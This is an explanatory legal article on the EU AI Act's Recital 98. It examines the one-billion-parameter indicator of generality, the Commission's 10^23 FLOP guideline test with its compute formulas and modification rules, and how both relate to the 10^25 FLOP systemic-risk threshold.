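# The EU AI Act's one-billion-parameter indicator for general-purpose AI models (Recital 98)

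## What does Recital 98 say, and what legal weight does it have?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One of its chapters sets duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models", a class that includes the large language models behind chatbots. Recital 98, a single sentence in the Act's preamble, says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general. Whether a provider has duties under that chapter depends on whether its model counts as general, so the recital can matter a good deal, at least to the makers of smaller models.

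A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. These numbers, which the US telecommunications agency NTIA calls "weights", help determine the model's output for a given input. Self-supervision is training in which the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, a model predicts the next word of a text, and its prediction is compared with the word that actually follows. A token is a word or piece of a word, and developers measure text training data in tokens. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one arithmetic step on numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

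### The definition and its recitals

Article 3(63) gives the binding definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" however its provider markets it, and can be built into many kinds of downstream system. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It sets no numerical threshold. It covers general models "including where" developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, so a model can qualify without being trained this way.

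Recital 97 of the EU AI Act says the definition of a general-purpose AI model is meant to be functional, based on the model's generality and its competence at many distinct tasks. The definition doesn't depend on the training method, which may be self-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning (training through rewards). The recital also distinguishes models from systems: a model becomes part of a system when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks.

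The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, adds that a model confined to one modality, such as audio, may still be general if that modality is flexible enough. A model that its developer has tuned to be especially good at one task may also be general. These criteria concern what a model can do, and *AI Act* (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, likewise summarises the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A parameter count instead describes how the developer built the model.

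### What follows for a provider

Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives the provider of a general-purpose AI model four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it on request to national authorities or the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers);
- to give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
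- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the opt-outs of rights holders;
- to publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Open-source providers are partly exempt. The first two duties do not apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, but the copyright policy and public summary are still required. A small company that openly releases a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the EU market therefore still has those two duties if the model counts as general. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a more heavily regulated class for which the Act's main test is training compute above 10^25 FLOP.

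The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025).

### Reading the sentence closely

Recital 98 of the EU AI Act opens by allowing that generality "could, inter alia, also be determined by a number of parameters". It then picks out models that meet three conditions together:

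1. they have at least a billion parameters;
2. their developers trained them with a large amount of data;
3. the training used self-supervision at scale.

Any such model "should be considered to display significant generality" and to be competent at a wide range of tasks.

The second and third conditions repeat the aside about training in Article 3(63) word for word. Only the size condition is new, but the recital also uses the training differently. Article 3(63) allows for general models to be trained this way, whereas the recital treats this training, together with the size, as grounds for considering a model general.

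A model with fewer than a billion parameters can still be a general-purpose AI model. The recital's phrase "inter alia" means "among other things", so size is one indicator and a regulator may look at others. The recital treats models with all three features as general, but this implies nothing about models that lack one. It doesn't cover a model of 600 million parameters or a large model that owes its abilities mostly to reinforcement learning, but either is a general-purpose AI model if it competently performs many distinct tasks.

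The Act doesn't define several of the terms in Recital 98. It gives no figure for a "large amount of data", in tokens or any other unit, and it isn't clear what, if anything, "at scale" adds to that phrase. It also has no rule for counting parameters. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, hold many parameters but use only some of them for each token. A model that holds 4 billion and uses 800 million at a time is above the one-billion line only if the unused parameters count. A similar problem arises when a developer trains a small add-on to somebody else's model, because the add-on may have a few million parameters and the combination several billion.

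### What a recital can do in EU law

Recitals set out the reasons for a law, and the articles after them contain the rules. A much-quoted statement of the difference comes from *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), in which the European Court of Justice considered a Swedish prosecution over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed with a gene for excessive muscle growth. A directive barred member states from refusing the semen of pure-bred bulls that another member state had accepted after prescribed tests. But one of its recitals called for avoiding "any impairment of the pedigree" and for bulls free of hereditary defects, and the Swedish court asked whether this allowed a national ban.

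The Court answered no, holding that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on it to derogate from the act's provisions. The Court still considered the recital, found no contradiction with the articles, and explained that the directive's system of tests was itself the means of keeping out the defects that the recital mentioned. An online commentary, *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, similarly states that a recital has no binding force by itself, but that courts and authorities use it when they interpret the articles.

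A two-billion-parameter model trained by self-supervision on an enormous collection of protein sequences would meet all three conditions of Recital 98. But if it could only predict a few properties of proteins, it still wouldn't be a general-purpose AI model, because Article 3(63) requires a wide range of distinct tasks and a recital cannot waive that requirement. For the same reason, the provider of a very capable model with fewer than one billion parameters can't use the recital to avoid the definition.

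The recital does have some force in borderline cases. "Significant generality" is vague, and reasonable readers could disagree about whether some models have it. An authority that relies on the one-billion-parameter indicator in such a case is interpreting a vague term with guidance the legislators provided for that purpose. This does not derogate from the Act's provisions, so *Nilsson* gives no ground for objecting.

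### Is it a presumption?

Commentators might well describe Recital 98 as a presumption of generality. The Act does contain a real presumption in Article 51(2), under which a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold "shall be presumed" to have high-impact capabilities. The difference between "shall" there and "should" in Recital 98 is not enough to establish the contrast, because EU legislators conventionally use "should" in recitals. For example, under a recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, certain guidelines "should be published" by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Under the matching article, they "shall be published" by that date, so the recital's "should" refers to a real obligation.

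No article of the Act turns Recital 98's one-billion-parameter indicator into a rule. The Act refers to parameter counts elsewhere but sets no figure. Providers must record them in the technical documentation, and they are among the criteria the authorities can use to designate a model as posing systemic risk, as Open Future, a European think tank, noted in *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

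A provider whose model crosses the Article 51(2) threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Act does not require providers to notify anyone when a model reaches a billion parameters, and it provides no procedure for contesting the inference drawn from that number.

So "presumption" is fair only in the everyday sense of a reasonable first guess. The legal sense, in which the other party has to prove the contrary, is too strong. The Commission has described the recitals inconsistently. Its question-and-answer page says they clarify which models "should be deemed" general, which is if anything stronger than "presumed". Its April 2025 consultation paper, in a copy on Open Future's website (2025), calls them "guidance already provided". This more modest description seems about right, and "indicator" is a safer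 word than "presumption".

### How the sentence got its wording

An earlier draft of the sentence was weaker. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* dates from 6 December 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act between Parliament, Council and Commission. Its recital accompanying the definition said that models with a billion parameters and the same sort of training "can display significant generality", which few people would dispute. A further sentence cited the fast pace of technology and called for a Commission power "to update the technical elements of the definition".

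The negotiators had changed both by the time the member states' representatives endorsed a version of the EU AI Act on 2 February 2024. In Recital 60b of that version, such models "should be considered as displaying" generality, and the sentence about updates was gone. Although this wording was firmer than December's, the opening clause became more tentative. In December the number of parameters "can" help determine generality, and by February it "could". The final Act made changes of style, with "inter alia" replacing "among other criteria", and kept a stray "Whereas" at the front, as in the 1987 directive in *Nilsson*. None of the three versions gives a reason for choosing a billion.

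No other provision of the final Act gives the Commission the power to update the definition. Article 97 lists the provisions under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts, which are measures that adjust details of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. The list includes Article 51(3), on the systemic-risk thresholds, and two paragraphs of Article 53, on documentation, but nothing in Article 3, which contains the definition. Even the December draft seems to have included the power only in its recital, since its articles on general-purpose models let the Commission amend the systemic-risk threshold but not the definition.

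Changing the definition therefore takes new legislation. The Commission can still publish its own interpretation, and in July 2025 it issued non-binding guidelines that set a training-compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that is roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.

The United States had adopted a parameter floor a few weeks before the December compromise. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with "at least tens of billions of parameters". The model also had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision, apply across a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

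The order's parameter threshold clearly resembles the one in Recital 98, but it worked differently. A model had to meet every condition in the order, so one with five billion parameters did not qualify, however dangerous it was. Recital 98 treats large size as a sign of generality without treating small size as evidence against it. The December compromise defined a floating-point operation in exactly the order's words, which may indicate copying or a common source. This shared wording is not evidence that the one-billion figure came from the order, since the order's figure is at least ten times larger.

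NTIA observed that AI researchers often used "foundation model" without requiring a minimum number of parameters. On 20 January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had set the American minimum, as the Congressional Research Service records in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added some prohibitions. In Article 3, it rewrote the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of smaller enterprises, but it did not change point 63. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only Article 56(6), which concerns the assessment of codes of practice, the voluntary rulebooks that providers can follow to show compliance, so the four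 duties in Article 53 are unchanged. None of the Omnibus's own 47 recitals addresses the definition of a general-purpose AI model or the figure of a billion parameters, so Recital 98 still has its 2024 wording.

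## How did the Commission turn a billion parameters into a compute test?

Neither Article 3(63) nor Recital 98 gives providers a complete test for whether a model is general-purpose. Providers now use the test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Under its "indicative criterion", a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

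### Why compute?

The Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check", because many companies must work out whether they are providers of a general-purpose AI model. It thought a precise list of capabilities and tasks was not feasible because the models and their uses vary so much. The AI Office published an earlier version of the test in April 2025 in *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working document for public comment. It also ruled out benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, as "still too immature" for reliable classification. But the Commission said in a footnote to the July guidelines that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

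This left measures of how a developer built the model. The number of parameters is the easiest to look up, but Recital 98 also requires a large amount of data. Training compute reflects both, because it is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. The Commission could therefore set one threshold instead of two, for a quantity it considers "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

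A drawback of using a single number is that very different models can have the same training compute. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens uses as much compute as one with 36 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The compute test gives the same result for both, although the first has fewer than the one billion parameters in Recital 98 and the second has 36 times that number.

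The condition on output draws on Recital 99, which gives large generative models as an example of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission argues that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. It considers image and video generators narrower, but includes text-to-image and text-to-video models because they can produce many kinds of visual content. The condition excludes some models that Recital 98 would cover. For example, the protein model imagined in the previous section generates no language, images or video, so it fails the indicative criterion however much compute its developer used.

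### Two ways to estimate training compute

For language models of the usual design, the transformer, the European Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

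The formula is meant for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other neural networks, the provider multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. Recital 98 doesn't say how to treat a mixture of experts, but this method largely settles it, because parameters that a token doesn't use add almost nothing to the operations. The AI Office had been more explicit in April, when it defined P as the number of parameters active in each pass. A model that has 4 billion parameters but uses only 800 million for each token reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 21 trillion tokens, whereas a dense model with 4 billion parameters reaches it after about 4 trillion.

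The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

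Providers may estimate compute by any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. For the 10^23 test, they count only the compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. The rules for the systemic-risk threshold are broader.

### From 10^22 to 10^23

In April the AI Office proposed a threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 FLOP of training compute. It would presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training compute was above that threshold, and that a text or image model below the threshold was not. Either presumption could be rebutted with evidence.

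The AI Office based the number on four models with roughly one billion parameters:

- a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, at 2 × 10^22 FLOP;
- a language model with 1 billion, at 3 × 10^21;
- a language model with 3.8 billion, at 7.5 × 10^22;
- an image generator with 1 billion, at 1.2 × 10^23.

These estimates differ by a factor of 40, so 10^22 was at best a rough summary of them. The second model was below the proposed threshold even though it had exactly the one billion parameters that Recital 98 specifies.

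The July guidelines raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP and dropped the first two models from the list. According to a footnote, several of the April examples had used less compute than this, but the European Commission considered them "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope" because non-commercial actors such as academic groups had trained them purely for research. The 3.8-billion-parameter model stayed on the list, although its training compute is also below the threshold.

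This reason is open to question, because who trained a model doesn't affect how many tasks it can perform. A company that trained the same 1.1-billion-parameter model on the same data would get an equally general result. The better defence is that the Commission was trying to define "a large amount of data" and used commercial practice as its standard. The guidelines describe 10^23 FLOP as typical for one-billion-parameter models trained on large amounts of data "as of the time of writing". But a threshold tied to common practice will tend to rise as developers train small models on more data, even if models at the old level remain just as capable.

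The consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and was open to model providers, companies that build on models, civil society, academics and public authorities. The Commission says it took into account their input and advice from a pool of experts set up by its Joint Research Centre. It also presented an earlier version to the member states on 30 June. The footnote doesn't attribute the tenfold increase to any of these groups.

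The Commission also replaced the presumption with an "indicative criterion", a softer term that suits a non-binding document. However, a later paragraph of the guidelines still refers to the 10^23 threshold for a model "being presumed to be" general-purpose.

### How much data does a billion-parameter model need?

A model with exactly one billion parameters uses 6 × 10^9 FLOP per training token under the first formula. It reaches the April threshold of 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and the final threshold of 10^23 after about 17 trillion.

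Those are very large amounts of data for a model of this size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute, and their work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a one-billion-parameter model at that ratio takes 20 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the threshold. At the same ratio, a model would need about 29 billion parameters to reach 10^23 FLOP.

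Developers of small models often go far beyond this ratio because a small model is cheap to run, and a long training period can pay for itself once many people use the model. The eight models in the annex to the guidelines are examples. The European Commission doesn't name them, but it gives these figures:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
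| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (image) | 1 billion | not given | 10^23 |
| C (language) | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D (language) | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F (language) | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G (language) | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
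| H (language) | 1 billion | not given | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Model A was trained on about 870 tokens per parameter and Model C on 60,000. Half of the eight estimates are between 1.3 and 1.8 × 10^23, so the threshold is towards the low end of the sample.

The one-billion-parameter indicator and the compute test give different results for two of these models. Model A has almost four billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, a large amount of data by most standards, but its compute is below 10^23 FLOP. Model C has fewer than one billion parameters, but its developer used so much data that its compute exceeds the threshold.

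Model C raises no legal conflict, because the recital doesn't address models below a billion parameters. Model A is harder, because the Commission presents its test as building on Recital 98, yet the test suggests the model isn't general-purpose when under the recital it should be considered so. The provider of such a model would be unwise to rely on the compute figure alone, since the guidelines don't bind the courts and the recital at least comes from the legislators.

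The estimate for Model H looks too high. It comes from the hardware formula, applied to 370,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H100 chips with an assumed utilisation of 50%. For 6 × P × D to give the same answer, a one-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the table. Perhaps the chips ran well below 50% of their peak speed, or the hours included work that the token formula leaves out. If Model H trained on fewer than 17 trillion tokens, as Models A, F and G did, the token formula would put it below the threshold. (It may be Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, but that is only an inference from its size and type.)

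The two methods can agree closely when the inputs are good. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model in the April document, the AI Office got 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP from the token formula and 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP from the hardware formula, for which it used the 56% utilisation given in the model's documentation.

### Exceptions

Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that meets the criterion is still not a general-purpose AI model if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines also make an exception for a model that doesn't meet the criterion but is significantly general and can competently perform such a range of tasks, which makes it a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission also cautions in its FAQ that the criterion is "not an absolute rule".

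One of the guidelines' examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to transcribe speech. It meets both parts of the criterion, since its compute is ten times the threshold and its output is text. But if transcription is all it can do competently, it is not a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission also excludes a model trained with the same compute to simulate weather patterns. That model doesn't meet the criterion because it doesn't generate language, or images or video from text, and its range of tasks is also narrow.

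The Commission's examples don't always match its criterion. One is a model that only increases the resolution of images, which the Commission says meets the criterion because it "can generate images". But the criterion requires generating images from text, which an upscaling model needn't be able to do. The April proposal covered image generation of any kind and used a similar example, so the mismatch is probably left over from that version. It doesn't change the outcome, because the model is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

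More consequentially, the final guidelines specify that "text" includes code and omit an example the AI Office gave in April. In that example, the provider of a model trained only on code might rebut the presumption because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines don't rule out this argument, but providers can no longer cite an official example to support it.

All the guidelines' examples of exceptions are models too narrow to count as general-purpose. None is a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP that counts as general-purpose anyway, so the makers of small but capable models have little guidance. The guidelines do include a text model trained with 10^22 FLOP, but the Commission stipulates that it can't perform a wide range of tasks.

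### Modifying somebody else's model

Many European companies don't train models from scratch but fine-tune existing ones, training them further on their own data. If every such company became the provider of a new general-purpose AI model, the duties would fall on a very large number of businesses. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that companies making only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened".

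The guidelines therefore set a second compute test. A company that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is also an indicative criterion for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For a small add-on to a large model, the test counts the compute used to train the add-on, however few parameters it has.

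Suppose a company wants to train Model E further and adjust all of its 1.7 billion parameters. The original training used 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the company becomes a provider only if it uses more than about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which takes about 12 trillion tokens. The much stricter April proposal set a fixed threshold at a third of the general one, or roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which the company would have crossed after about 300 billion tokens.

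The European Commission justifies the relative threshold by noting that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover a company that trained a large model on a modest amount of data but not one that trained a small model on much more. With a relative threshold, model size roughly cancels out, so the test is whether the new data amounts to more than a third of the original data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet this test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

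Many companies won't have the figure required to apply this rule, since developers don't always disclose their training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. (For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25.) This fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. For example, if the original developer used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 10^24 FLOP before it becomes a provider, about 30 times more than the fallback allows.

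A company that becomes a provider in this way has lighter duties than the original developer. It only has to document the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary only have to cover the data it used to make the modification.

### Have the guidelines changed since July 2025?

The text published in July 2025 was formally a draft. The Commission was to adopt it once translations into all EU languages were ready, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). BioDiritto's *EU* (2025), a University of Trento summary, dates the adoption to November 2025 and describes the same criterion, exceptions and one-third rule as the draft.

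The threshold was still 10^23 FLOP a year after publication, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* of 30 July 2026. The European Commission's public page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no revision. The Commission has committed to reviewing the guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them.

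Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, so a provider is likely to encounter the 10^23 figure well before any court considers what Recital 98 means. When the guidelines came out, The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and another 126 that might have been.

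## How does the indicator relate to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk?

Recital 98's billion parameters and the guidelines' 10^23 FLOP help determine whether a model is general-purpose. The 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51(2) applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model with such capabilities is classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties.

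Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread through the many products built on a model. The effect may come from the model's wide reach or from harm to interests such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The weather model described in the guidelines wouldn't be classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, even with 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, because it isn't general-purpose.

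### The three lines side by side

| | One billion parameters | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Recital 98 | Commission guidelines | Article 51(2) |
| What it helps decide | Whether a model is general-purpose | Whether the Commission treats a model as general-purpose | Whether a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities |
| Legal force | Aid to interpretation | Not binding, but the basis of the Commission's enforcement | Binding, as a rebuttable presumption |
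| Who can change it | Parliament and Council, by new legislation | The Commission, by amending its guidelines | The Commission, by delegated act, or the legislators |
| How a provider can contest it | No set procedure; argue from Article 3(63) | Show that the model is an exception; only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively | Submit arguments to the Commission with the notification |

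The number with the least legal force, the recital's billion parameters, is also the hardest to change.

### How far apart are they?

A dense model with one billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP under the token formula. That is about 46 times the 36 trillion tokens used for Models C and E, the highest token count in the guidelines' annex.

In practice, developers reach 10^25 FLOP with models much larger than one billion parameters. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches 10^23 FLOP at about 1.1 billion parameters and 10^25 FLOP at about 110 billion. With 36 trillion tokens, it reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 46 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the systemic-risk threshold.

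### Two ways of counting compute

The 10^23 FLOP test counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, while the European Commission applies the 10^25 FLOP threshold to cumulative training compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The biggest addition is likely to be the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data produced by another model. The provider must count this compute if the data aren't publicly accessible, including the compute for samples it discarded. If it builds a model from existing weights, for example by merging two models, it must also count the compute used to train those weights.

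Several other kinds of compute don't count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- exploratory research that only taught the developers something;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning;
- training the parent model used in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one.

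These rules can produce very different totals for the same small model. Suppose a company trains a one-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, all generated privately by its own 30-billion-parameter model. Training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 line. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which the company leaves out for the 10^23 test but must include for the 10^25 test. If it kept only one generated token in ten, generation would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total would be more than half the systemic-risk threshold. Few companies would use this much compute on a small model, but the example shows that the 1,700 trillion tokens above are not a strict minimum.

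The exclusion for distillation works in the other direction, because the parent model's training compute doesn't count toward the smaller model's total. A developer can use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model, then distill much of its ability into a smaller one whose own total stays below 10^25. The exclusion is understandable, since counting the parent's training would put almost every small model distilled from a leading one in the systemic-risk class, but it means that a distilled model's counted compute can understate its capability.

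*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse components of existing models, expand a trained model, or use more compute when the model answers questions. The Commission's rule on existing weights seems to deal with part of this problem, but compute used to answer users' questions doesn't count because it isn't training compute.

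### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

The two-week period for notifying the European Commission can start before training does. The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general capabilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining how they calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring cumulative compute, since later training can take the model over it.

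*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that developers would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It notes that such an early notification has limited value for assessing risk, because there is no trained model to assess, and recommends further submissions after training.

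To rebut the presumption, a provider can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the European Commission strongly advises adding other relevant facts, including the number of parameters. A low count might therefore help the provider's case. Safety measures won't help, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a systemic risk, not as proof that none exists. The extra duties continue to apply unless and until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments.

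### Designation below 10^25 FLOP

Staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee that a model stays out of the class. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the high-impact models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act gives the criteria:

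- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens;
- training compute, or indications of it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the types of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
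- the number of registered end-users.

Recital 98 therefore treats a billion parameters as evidence of generality, while Annex XIII uses the parameter count to help assess whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The annex sets no figure for parameters, and a billion would hardly suggest that a model is that capable. It also doesn't rank its criteria, so a small model could in principle be classified as having systemic risk because of its other features.

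The European Commission's preliminary view is that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for the models behind AI agents. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another external study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, proposes a way to measure reach, because problems such as bias can become systemic when a model is widely used. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with only 10^24 FLOP.

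A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

### The extra duties

Article 55 adds four duties to those that every provider of a general-purpose AI model has under Article 53:

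- to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A small provider can meet most of its Article 53 duties with paperwork. Article 55 requires continuing technical work, because the European Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is no longer in use. The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

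The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice. Harmonised standards would give providers more certainty, since following one creates a legal presumption of compliance. But as of October 2026, the Commission hadn't asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service.

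### How many models are above each line?

At least 201 models exceeded 10^23 FLOP as of July 2025, and there may be more now. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* notes that this is roughly the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It is therefore no longer a large amount of compute for a serious developer.

The number of models whose providers already face enforcement is smaller. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported finding 39 of the public summaries of training content that Article 53 requires (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab thought another 20 models should have had one, which makes about 59 in total. That total leaves out models whose providers have until August 2027 to comply, and Epoch AI's count includes models whether or not anyone offers them in the EU.

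Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, and 22 others that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so this count is also a minimum. It is quite uncertain, because Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and infers many of the others from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, that method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

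The list has grown since then. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

### Will the Commission move the 10^25 line?

A fixed threshold fits poorly with a definition that refers to the most advanced models. The European Commission says the standard for high-impact capabilities will change as models improve. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. A company that trained a similar model with the same compute today would be far behind the leaders, but it would still have to notify the Commission and rebut the presumption.

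Under Article 51(3), the Commission must adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute. But if the Commission wants to concentrate on a few models, it also has a reason to raise the threshold as cheaper computing lets more companies exceed it.

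Erben and colleagues recommend raising the 10^25 FLOP threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Raising the threshold fits the Act's definition, which compares models with the most advanced ones at the time. Lowering it would make more sense if the law targeted a fixed level of capability.

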